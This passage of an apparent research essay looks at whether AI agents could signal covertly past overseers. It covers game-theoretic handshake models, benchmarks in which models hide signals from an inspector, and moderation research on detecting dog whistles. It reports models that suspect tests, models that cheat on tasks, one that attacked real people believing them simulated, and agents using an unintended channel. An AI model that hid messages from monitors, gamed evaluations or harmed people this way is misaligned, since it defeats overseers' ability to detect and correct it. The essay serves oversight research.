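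This assumes that retraining never gets a team to give up the forbidden practice. If half of the retrained teams gave it up each time, the developer would end with about 18 offenders instead of 100, but the overseer would be unable to read any of them.

### The secret handshake

A covert signal might also help a few agents spread their own method through a population that uses a different one. The economist Arthur Robson worked out how in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). In his simplest case, everyone in a coordination game is stuck with the worse of two methods. Suppose that when two agents meet, each earns 1 if both use the old method, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ.

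If a share e of the population switches to the new method, those agents earn 2e on average and everyone else earns 1 − e. The newcomers die out unless they make up more than a third of the population. Robson's newcomers also have a signal. They use the new method with anyone who gives the signal and the old one with everyone else. They earn 2e + (1 − e) = 1 + e on average while the others earn 1, so the newcomers can spread from any starting number.

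The trick also works in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only for a while. Let mutual cooperation pay 3 each and mutual betrayal 1 each, while an agent that betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves it with 0. Handshakers cooperate with each other and betray everyone else. Then imitators appear, who give the handshake and betray whoever answers it. If handshakers are a share h of the population and imitators a share m, the average payoffs are

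- handshakers: 1 + 2h − m
- imitators: 1 + 4h
- everyone else: 1

Imitators always do better than handshakers, and once imitators outnumber handshakers by more than two to one, handshakers do worse than even agents that never signal. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) adds that agents who betray everyone without signaling can then return the population to its original state.

A different handshake can restart the process. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that play can cycle between cooperation and betrayal this way. As new strategies become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. Cooperation generally does better when it yields much more than mutual betrayal and when betraying a cooperator gains little.

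In the coordination game, the handshake doesn't need to be secret, because an outsider who learned it could join in and everyone would earn 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone who learns the handshake can exploit those who use it, so it lasts only while potential imitators don't know it.

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point out two ways to stop a handshake from spreading. Either the population already uses every available signal, leaving none for newcomers, or it responds to the newcomers' signal in a way that leaves them worse off. Agents writing in English will never run out of unused phrases, so an overseer would have to rely on the second.

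In Heller and Mohlin's own model, agents can give up some payoff to become sophisticated enough to deceive others about what they intend. When an agent could gain by betraying its partner, cooperation is stable only if that gain is less than the payoff given up divided by the probability of fooling a naive partner. If sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 1, cooperation in the example above, where the gain is 2, can last when deception works 40% of the time (1/0.4 = 2.5) but not when it works 60% of the time (1/0.6 ≈ 1.7).

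Copies of one model that share a goal are closer to the coordination game, since they have little reason to betray each other. Imitators are unlikely to come from inside the group, so a handshake could last longer than it would among people. But the overseer could act as an imitator by learning the signal and using it to find out who responds. The agents would then be under pressure to switch to a signal the overseer hasn't learned, as Wiseman and Yilankaya's handshakers are when imitators learn theirs.

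## Can current models signal to each other past an ordinary reader?

Some can, at least when asked to. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) turns Lewis's signaling game into a test for language models. The sender gets two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", is told which one is the target, and writes a description of each. The receiver, a separate copy of the same model, sees both words with their descriptions and has to name the target without access to the sender's instructions or reasoning. Both copies have the rules of the game, but they have no shared history or prearranged code.

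The sender gets one of two sets of instructions. In the free version, it can write anything, including the answer. In the other version, it has to hide the signal from a reader who doesn't know about the game, and an inspector checks its message. The inspector, a small older model called GPT-4o-mini, flags a message only if it plainly gives the answer away. A flagged message counts as a failure, and the sender can't retry.

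### Seven models and 300 pairs of words

The models play each pair of words twice, with a different target each time, and succeed only if the receiver is right both times. A receiver that always picks the first description, or always prefers the word "hotel", will be right once and wrong once, and score nothing. Suppose a receiver learns nothing from the descriptions and picks the first word with probability p. Its chance of being right both times is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 25%, when p is a half. So a score well above 25% means that some information reached the receiver.

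A third of the pairs were near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", a third were abstract words, and a third were concrete ones. Shirnin and Kudelya expected the near-synonyms to be harder, but the kind of word made little difference for most models. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model succeeded.

| Model | Free to write anything | Told to hide the signal | Told to hide it, after inspection |
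|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 100 | 96.33 | 91.67 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 94.67 | 65 | 64 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 96.33 | 53.67 | 38.67 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 79.67 | 39 | 36.67 |
| **Qwen 3.6 Plus** | 96.67 | 39 | 36.67 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 98.33 | 24 | 23.33 |
| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B** | 69 | 8.67 | 4.67 |

The first column is a poor measure of covert signaling, because many senders stated which word was the target. The inspector mattered most for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which lost 45 of its 161 successes. More than a quarter of its successes had therefore depended on messages that a casual reader could see through. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 289.

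DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to chance level even though the inspector flagged hardly any of its successful messages. Shirnin and Kudelya had capped the sender's output, including its reasoning, at 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and this model often reached the cap while still working out how to hide the signal. A sender whose signals always worked, but which finished only half of its messages, would also score about 25%, so the score doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro's finished messages conveyed nothing.

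These scores also give rough estimates of the reception probabilities in the payoff example, assuming that the two rounds are independent and that a receiver who misses the signal has a 50% chance of guessing right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 96.33% implies that its partner receives the signal with a probability of about 0.96. Gemini 3 Flash's 65% implies 0.61, almost the same as the 0.6 that van der Does and colleagues estimated for people reading covert tweets from their own side. The inspector flagged about 2.4% of the individual messages behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes. If an overseer were no better than that, covert signaling would pay off more than silence for this model unless the penalty was at least about 40 times the benefit.

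### How far the result goes

An actual overseer should do better than the inspector, because Shirnin and Kudelya did not instruct the inspector to look for hidden signals. They wanted it to stand in for a typical reader and left detectors that actively search for such signals to future work. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found them consistent with its instructions. The inspector is what Henderson and McCready call a naive listener, and the 91.67% figure measures what gets past that kind of listener.

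The receiver had an easier job than an agent would have at work. It knew that one of two words was the target and that the sender was trying to tell it which. Shirnin and Kudelya made several informal attempts with receivers that didn't know this, and none succeeded. These attempts weren't systematic, so they are weak evidence, but they concern the case that matters most in practice. An agent reading a colleague's progress report usually has no reason to look for a second meaning. People can recognize a dog whistle without being told to look for one, but they have spent years hearing who uses the phrase.

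Each message also carried little information, since it only had to indicate one of two words. Ten such choices could identify one plan out of about a thousand. If each choice were received correctly as often as the inspected scores imply, and independently of the others, all ten would be correct 65% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The study tested what models can do on request, not whether agents would signal covertly without being asked. It used only English and one fixed set of instructions for each role. The runs ended in May 2026, so the study doesn't cover the latest models.

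Shirnin and Kudelya also tested whether a sender could mislead the receiver, by telling senders to steer it toward the wrong word while leaving the receiver's instructions unchanged. On a set of 30 pairs, after inspection, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 40% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 23% of the time, which is about chance. Farrell and Gibbons's model raises the same problem of the impostor. A receiver that is better at reading covert signals has more to lose by trusting whoever sends them.

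### Is a model family an in-group?

If two copies understand each other because of their shared training, a model from another family should be an outsider. To test this, Shirnin and Kudelya had three of the models read each other's signals on the same 30 pairs. The senders hid their signals as before and weren't told that a different model would read them.

| Sender | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Read by gpt-oss-120b | Read by Qwen 3.6 Plus |
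|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 100% | 70% | 53% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| **Qwen 3.6 Plus** | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Every mixed pairing did worse than the matched ones, but the comparison is unfair because it used only 30 pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. That selection guaranteed the matched pairings' 100% scores. Over all 300 pairs, gpt-oss-120b correctly interpreted its own copy's signals only 54% of the time before inspection. The gap would probably be smaller if matched and mixed pairings were tested on the same new words.

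The table does show that outsiders can read many of the signals. Gemini 3.1 Pro understood gpt-oss-120b on 25 of the 30 pairs. Only the weakest result, 12 out of 30, is hard to tell from luck, since a receiver guessing at random would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Families therefore look like in-groups whose signals outsiders can partly read. This fits the focal-point results, where models from different families also coordinated less well.

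The in-group may not be a whole model family, either. The mixed test used one model from each of three families, so it can't distinguish traits shared across a family from those specific to one model. An obvious next step is to test whether Gemini 3 Flash can read Gemini 3.1 Pro's signals. If it can't, the in-group is much smaller than a family, and a developer's other models would be outsiders too.

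### Numbers with no assigned meaning

Descriptions in English give models a lot of common ground, and *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) removed nearly all of it. In the January version of the study, two copies of GPT-4o played four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each chose whether to cooperate. In some runs they first exchanged messages of ten numbers. The researchers told them to communicate but didn't say what any number meant. For comparison, other agents produced ten numbers without being told to communicate, and in a third condition a program supplied random numbers.

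To check the messages for structure, the researchers measured their entropy on a scale from 0, if the same number always appears, to 1, if all numbers appear equally often. In single-round games with ordinary decimal numbers, agents trying to communicate scored between 0.39 and 0.54. The other agents scored about 0.96, and the random program scored 0.98. So strong structure appeared only when someone had told the agents to signal.

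Messages can have structure without conveying meaning, though. If a sender always hangs one lantern, the signal has zero entropy and the lookouts learn nothing from it. Some of GPT-4o's messages came close to this. In ten-round games where cooperation was always the best choice, a single number made up 83% of everything the agents sent.

In the October version, Buscemi and colleagues added Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, and also examined how agents responded to the messages they received. Agents' choices depended on the numbers other agents sent them. Random numbers had no such effect in single-round games and only a chance-level effect in repeated games, so the receivers were responding to something in the messages.

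The models' responses to the messages followed no common pattern. When two "selfish" copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 2% of the time after talking in English and 53% of the time after exchanging decimal numbers. With GPT-4o, English increased cooperation between selfish agents, but numbers didn't. A receiver may react to a number without doing what the sender wanted. *For Your Eyes Only* is stronger evidence on this point because the receiver had to arrive at one particular answer.

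The January version called the numerical messages "covert", and the October version called them "instructed signalling". The new name is better because anyone who sees a bare row of numbers will suspect a code.

### When the eavesdropper is paying attention

The inspector in *For Your Eyes Only* was an easy opponent, and the board game Decrypto provides a harder one. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the game for language models. Two partners share four secret words, numbered one to four. Each turn, one of them draws a three-digit code and gives three public hints, one for the word each digit refers to. The partner and an eavesdropper each try to guess the code, and then everyone learns the answer.

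The eavesdropper never sees the secret words. On the first turn it can only guess, with a 1 in 24 chance of being right, but it improves as it sees more hints for each word. The partners lose after two misunderstandings or two interceptions and win if they last eight turns. The game tests whether a sender can be clear to one attentive listener and obscure to another. It doesn't test whether a signal can go unnoticed, because the eavesdropper knows that there is a secret.

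Human pairs played ten games against Llama 3.1 70B as the eavesdropper and won 40% of them. Lupu and colleagues then replayed the games with other models, either as the eavesdropper or in place of the human who had to understand the hints. The models did better as eavesdroppers than as partners. The human pairs' win rate dropped to 20% when DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 was the eavesdropper. Pairs of a human and a model won 17% of games with Claude 3.7, 7% with DeepSeek-R1 and 3% with GPT-4o.

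When models played every role, the eavesdropper usually won, and Lupu and colleagues attributed much of this to the hints. They asked the models giving hints to predict what the eavesdropper would guess. Except for Llama, the models predicted that it would crack the code on nearly every turn, including the first, when it knew nothing. The real rate was about 52%. A sender who expected the code to be cracked should have chosen different hints. Covert signaling requires a sender to keep track of what the eavesdropper doesn't know, and the models seem to have failed to do this.

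The newest of these models, Claude 3.7, dates from early 2025, so the scores are a historical baseline and provide little evidence of what today's models could do.

In Decrypto, the language models did no better with copies of themselves than with other models. But when two simple programs were each built on a different table of word associations, copies of the same program understood each other even through remote hints, which the other program mostly misread. So a shared background can help partners in this game understand hints that outsiders misread, but the language models of 2025 weren't making much use of it. The newer models in *For Your Eyes Only* may be doing so, or a shared background may matter less in Decrypto, where the partners start with a secret in common.

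### What if a model suspects a test?

In all these experiments, the models had reason to think someone was testing them. Advanced models increasingly suspect this even when nobody tells them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

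According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), in 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The report also mentions an OpenAI finding that agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning once they know they are being monitored.

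Models don't always behave differently when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one, and naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

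A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, though at first it seems to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which the model often cheated, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The two results are compatible because the line also hinted at what the test was measuring. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

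Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that awareness of being tested commonly affects the model's choices, but they don't show how large the effect is. In 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

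During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

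A model that suspects it is being tested can hide an ability but can't fake one, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on *For Your Eyes Only* stands whatever the model thought was going on. The low scores are less certain because, as Shirnin and Kudelya acknowledge, models that recognized the test might have held back. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the low scorers, can tell when it is being evaluated. Nothing in the results suggests that it held back here, and the token cap is a simpler explanation for its low score.

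A test of whether agents would signal covertly without being asked is harder to interpret, because suspicion could push the result either way. An agent that suspects a test also suspects that there is an overseer, which raises its estimate of r_O in the payoff example and favors silence. But if it thinks nothing in the test is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did, it may also think the penalty isn't real and signal more than it would at work. AISI has the same difficulty with its sabotage tests. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test.

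## What has content moderation learned about finding coded language?

Content moderators have had the overseer's problem for much longer than AI developers. They and their software read enormous numbers of messages, some written in the hope that moderators will miss the point. Researchers on this problem study coded language, a term for words used with a hidden meaning. It covers dog whistles, euphemisms and altered spellings.

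Finding coded language involves discovery, which is learning that a term has a coded sense, and recognition, which is deciding whether a given sentence uses that sense. For example, "soy" refers to a bean in most sentences, but parts of the online right use it to mock men they consider weak and liberal. Current AI models are fairly good at recognizing which sense is meant when they know both, but discovering an unknown sense remains hard. If AI agents had developed their own convention, their overseer would have to start with discovery.

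### Recognizing a code that is already on a list

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They classified each entry by whether it belongs to formal politics or online slang, and by what kind of person it marks the speaker as. They also used Henderson and McCready's distinction between identifying dog whistles, which only mark the speaker, and enriching ones, which also change what the sentence is about. The glossary has more than 70 entries in each of the antisemitic, racist and transphobic categories.

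The glossary's entries came from academic papers, news reports, blogs and wikis. Mendelsohn and colleagues were outsiders to nearly all the groups concerned, and they point out that insiders have little incentive to help, since a dog whistle is less useful once it is documented. The glossary therefore contains mostly codes that outsiders had already discovered.

To see how an ordinary filter handles dog whistles, the researchers took 237 hateful sentences with a blank for the target group and filled the blank with the group's usual name, a slur or a dog whistle. They ran the results through Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how toxic readers would find a text. Sentences with dog whistles scored as less toxic than the same sentences with either alternative. On average, sentences with slurs also scored lower than those with the groups' usual names, perhaps because the software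 didn't recognize that some of the slurs referred to people.

The language model GPT-3 gave a term's hidden meaning 8.5% of the time when asked with no further help, and 54.3% of the time when given a definition of dog whistles and a hint that the meaning was secret. When asked to come up with dog whistles, it produced 69% of the glossary's formal entries but only 13% of the online ones.

A glossary can't say whether a particular speaker means the hidden sense. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit and the records of Congress for the glossary's terms and found about seven million passages. They first tested people and models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The 62 crowd workers were right about whether one was present 66.8% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 85% of the time. Saying what the dog whistle meant was harder.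 The best model, an early version of Google's Gemini that had seen a few worked examples, reached an F1 score of 73.5%, while the crowd workers reached 29.7%. (F1 combines precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the real cases it finds. It is high only if both are.)

Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They told GPT-4 a term's hidden meaning, showed it ten sentences containing the term and asked which ones used it in that sense. They repeated the question three times and kept only the consistent answers. The method produced a dataset of 16,550 coded examples from 100,000 randomly chosen passages. In a test beforehand, about 96% of the examples it picked out were really coded, but when the researchers checked 400 from the finished dataset by hand, 85.3% were.

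Some of the errors came from an out-of-date glossary. It lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users were applying the word to liberals. Most of the other errors involved people discussing a code without using it themselves. In 2001, for instance, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that the American campaign against terrorism might become a war against Islam. Agents' logs could cause the same confusion, since an agent that reports a suspicious phrase has to repeat it.

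### What newer models have changed

*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a harmful meaning. One is "Android", which some people use for anyone they consider poor or tasteless, in contrast to iPhone owners. The test had 490 sentences that used such terms harmfully and 134 that used new slang innocently. The researchers also noted which terms Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, already recognized. The table gives the percentage of harmful sentences that each system caught.

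| System | All terms | Terms Qwen2.5-7B knew | Terms it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perspective API** | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 55.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash (preview)** | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task** | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, trained and with web search** | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

Models released later generally did better, probably because they were trained on more recent text. A small model could catch up by searching for terms. Its accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged only 2 of the 134 innocent sentences. Without search, the trained model still caught most of the unfamiliar terms, but its explanations were often wrong. For example, it correctly flagged a sentence with a term that sounds like "mentally ill" but explained the term as meaning someone emotionally detached.

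Cui and colleagues tested only codes that the public web already explains. They counted a term as harmful if the first page of Google results showed the harmful meaning, and their model could then search for much the same evidence. The rule kept them from reading insults into innocent slang, but it excluded any code that only insiders know.

Results are lower on more varied material. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had two trained annotators label 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Three models then judged whether each post contained coded language, with and without a guide to the general ways people encode meanings. The researchers repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

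| Model | English, no guide | English, with guide | Chinese, no guide | Chinese, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 78.5 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 82.2 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 79.8 | 82.8 | 54.9 | 62.9 |

The guide always helped, though sometimes only a little. This is encouraging for an overseer because a guide to general mechanisms goes out of date more slowly than a list of words. However, 44.8% of the English posts contained coded language, far more than a moderator would normally see. Firoozfar and colleagues say that such a system could help with a first screening but can't justify automatic enforcement. The annotators' knowledge also limits the results. If both annotators missed a code, they labeled the post ordinary, and a model that noticed the code was marked wrong.

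Once somebody has picked out a suspicious word, examples of its use can help a language model work out what it means. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to define terms from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. For the Incels terms, it was right 44.7% of the time when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% of the time when given fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word. The figure for Stormfront with ten posts was lower, at 73.5%, probably because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is harder to guess from context. Examples can also mislead, as they did for one term when all ten posts happened to use the word literally.

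### Discovering a code nobody has listed

Most discovery methods start from seeds, codes that the researchers already know, and look for other words that people use in similar ways.

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear near it. A toy version with invented numbers shows how this helps and where it fails. Suppose the program only counts how often a word appears near "elite" and near "cocktail". On a far-right forum, the seed "globalist" scores (9, 1), and "cosmopolitan", which users there apply to Jews in much the same way, scores (8, 2). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

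(9 × 8 + 1 × 2) / (√(9² + 1²) × √(8² + 2²)) = 74 / 74.7 ≈ 0.99.

The maximum similarity is 1, so the search would find "cosmopolitan" at once. On a general website, most people who write "cosmopolitan" may mean the drink, and the word might score (2, 8). The similarity would then fall to 26 / 74.7, or about 0.35, and the search would probably miss it. Some users would still mean the code, but the program uses one list of numbers for all the word's senses, and those numbers mostly reflect the harmless ones.

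Masked-word prediction avoids this problem by working on one sentence at a time. The researcher hides the seed in a sentence, as in "we need to end the ___ experiment", and a language model ranks the words that could fill the gap. Words that rank highly in many such sentences become candidates. But ordinary words such as "failed" also fit, and the task provides no way to tell them from codes. The simpler versions also can't suggest phrases, because they fill the gap with a single item from a fixed vocabulary.

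Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, built a benchmark called FETCH! to compare such methods. They took a collection of posts and a list of the dog whistles known to occur in it, gave each method 20% of the list as seeds and kept the other 80% hidden. Each method returned its own list of candidates. Recall is the share of the hidden terms on that list, and precision is the share of the candidates that were hidden terms. Because a person would have to review every candidate, the final score gives precision (P) more weight than recall (R):

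F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

The easiest of the three collections was Kruk and colleagues' Reddit data, in which GPT-4 had found a dog whistle in every post. The second came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third, meant to be realistic, consisted of six million ordinary tweets and one million containing the wording of a known dog whistle.

Sasse and colleagues also designed EarShot, which compares whole posts instead of words. It represents each post's content as a list of numbers, then finds the most similar other post for each post containing a seed. In the direct version, a language model reads these matches and names any dog whistles. In the filtered version, a classifier first discards matches that don't seem hateful or coded, and a keyword program picks terms from the rest. The table compares the best results, in percent.

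| Collection | Posts | Best earlier method, F₀.₅ | Best EarShot version, F₀.₅ | Its precision | Its recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reddit** | 16,000 | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| **Gab** | 300,000 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| **Twitter** | 7 million | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

Sasse and colleagues say that the earlier methods scored below 5% and that EarShot's gains were 2 to 20 points. The first figure is slightly off, because word embeddings reached 5.9% on Reddit. EarShot's gains were about 17 points on Reddit, 4 on Gab and 2 on Twitter. The masked-word methods did worse than word embeddings on all three platforms.

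On Twitter, a reviewer would have had two poor options. The filtered version, which the table shows, found only about two of the roughly 140 hidden terms, though one in ten of its candidates was correct. The direct version with Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of the terms, but its precision was 0.94%, so a reviewer would have had to read more than a hundred candidates for each hidden term. One tweet in seven in the test data contained the wording of a dog whistle, which is surely far more than on the real Twitter.

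These results are for small, old models, and today's models would very likely do better. FETCH! isn't well suited to measuring how much better, because its hidden terms come from published glossaries and newer models have had more chances to read about them. The benchmark can also score a method too low, because it gives no credit for finding a code that is missing from the glossary.

EarShot mostly found older and better-known terms. It had trouble with recent ones and with phrases such as "Federal Reserve" that are usually meant literally. Its filter made this worse, because a classifier trained on hate speech is more likely to select posts with open slurs. Yet moderators would need a discovery method mainly for recent codes that also have an ordinary meaning.

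De Kock and colleagues instead found candidates by looking at who wrote a word and when. Doctoral researchers who specialize in these groups then checked 3,050 words from each forum, along with examples of their use. They accepted 1,401 for Incels and only 399 for Stormfront. These figures understate how good the method is, because De Kock and colleagues deliberately set a low bar so that the lists would include wrong answers. Still, the result depended heavily on thousands of judgments by people with years of experience.

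Llama 3.3 could only partly replace the experts. When it made the same judgments, its F1 score was 80% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. The Incels score depended heavily on a few word parts that users of that forum repeatedly combine, and without those words the best score was 71%. Adding example posts made most of the models more likely to label any word as in-group language, correctly or not. De Kock and colleagues suspect this is because the instructions said where the posts came from. If so, a monitor told to expect collusion may mistake ordinary work language for code.

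### What happens to a code after a ban

Much of the evidence on enforcement comes from eating-disorder communities on Instagram. Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags that promoted disordered eating and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags, and that these spellings became more complex over time. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the new spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community did.

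The comparison can't support the full headline's further claim that banning words makes things worse. People who followed a tag to its new spelling may already have been more seriously ill, in which case the ban separated them from other users without making anyone worse. Leaving such communities alone also has drawbacks. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared Twitter, Reddit and TikTok and found that weak moderation, as on Twitter, let echo chambers form and amplify pro-anorexia messages.

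It is clearer that the bans made these users harder to find. Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some had by then stopped using hashtags or other textual clues. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which bans lead to coded terms, which lead to more bans, while part of the signaling moves into images and sound, which a text filter can't detect. Instagram's users seem to have wanted each other's company, and banning a tag doesn't remove that motive. A review, *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, links the altered spellings to keeping a sense of community.

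People now call this kind of disguise algospeak when it is meant to fool a platform's software but not human readers. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on two Chinese platforms. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes a trade-off in which heavier disguise makes detection less likely but also leaves fewer readers able to understand the message. In the earlier payoff example, this means r_I falls along with r_O. So enforcement can reduce a message's reach even when it fails to remove the message.

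Public exposure can make a coded term useless without a ban, by removing its innocent explanation. During the 1988 presidential campaign, a group supporting George H. W. Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed a rape while on furlough. Critics soon called the appeal racist. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* tracks mentions of Horton in Congress. In 1988 the members who mentioned him were extremely conservative on average, but soon those who did were much more liberal, and the name no longer worked as a dog whistle. Other racial dog whistles remained in use, and the share of speeches containing them has fluctuated since the 1990s but stayed high. This resembles the cycling in Dunivin and Smaldino's model, where insiders replace a signal once outsiders have learned it.

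### Applying this to AI agents

A list of agents' codes would probably go out of date sooner than a list of human ones. A human code spreads through a large group over months or years, and journalists and wiki editors write about it. Two agents might settle on a convention in an afternoon, and nobody would write about it, so web search, which helped a lot with Chinese slang, would find nothing. Training may expose a monitor to thousands of human dog whistles without preparing it to recognize the agents' code.

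Discovery would have to begin with a seed, and it isn't obvious where the first would come from. An investigation after an incident might supply one, or a developer could ask agents to signal covertly in an experiment, as Shirnin and Kudelya did, and use the results. But methods like EarShot mainly find what resembles their seeds, so seeds from such an experiment could miss conventions that agents drift into during training, which may differ from signals made on request.

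Codes that turn up in one message out of a thousand cause trouble even for a very good monitor. Suppose a monitor did as well on agents' messages as Cui and colleagues' best model did on Chinese slang, catching 92.9% of the coded messages and wrongly flagging 1.5% of the others. A million messages would include 1,000 coded ones. The monitor would catch 929 of these and also flag about 15,000 innocent messages, so only 6% of its alarms would be real. (The innocent sentences in the Chinese test all contained new slang, so plain messages might cause fewer false alarms. On the other hand, the monitor would not have the web to help it.)

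However, false alarms may do less damage among agents than among people. Firoozfar and colleagues warn that vulnerable people also use coded language to protect themselves, and a moderator who removes their posts harms them. An overseer that pauses an agent to look into an odd phrase usually loses only some time and computing power. It can therefore reasonably investigate more alarms than a moderator could, as long as it doesn't punish agents for each one.

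The biggest difference between moderating people and monitoring agents is that a developer can keep everything its agents write to each other, along with what each agent did next. People delete posts, switch platforms and talk in private. If the developer discovers a code, it can search past messages for earlier uses. It can also collect every occurrence of a suspicious phrase, which is the kind of evidence that helped Llama 3.3 define unfamiliar words. Unlike a moderator, the developer can also restart an agent from a saved point and give it the same message again.

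This works only if the records are complete. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents communicated through a place that the company hadn't intended them to use. A single replay also proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same message on a second run. An agent may also change its behavior if it notices something artificial about the replay.

Good records could also make the false alarms manageable. If a second check had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would confirm about 863 of the 929 real cases and only 225 of the 15,000 false ones. About 79% of the remaining alarms would then be real, up from 6%. The second check needs different evidence, such as a record of what the receiving agent did after it read the message, because the same monitor rereading the same text would tend to repeat its mistakes.

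## Can overseers find coordination without reading the messages?

Platforms often find coordinated accounts from their behavior alone. A single username change is not unusual, but when a group of accounts takes turns using the same few usernames, somebody is probably organizing them. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui et al., 2020) gives a similar example and describes a general method for finding such groups. Overseers of AI agents could use this method too, and they wouldn't need a suspicious word to start from, as they usually would when searching for coded language.

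### Accounts that share too much

The method starts from a guess about what coordinated accounts would have in common, such as links, images, usernames or hours of activity, which Pacheco and colleagues call traces. A program records which accounts left which traces, scores each pair of accounts by how similar their traces are, discards the pairs with low scores, and groups the accounts that the remaining pairs connect.

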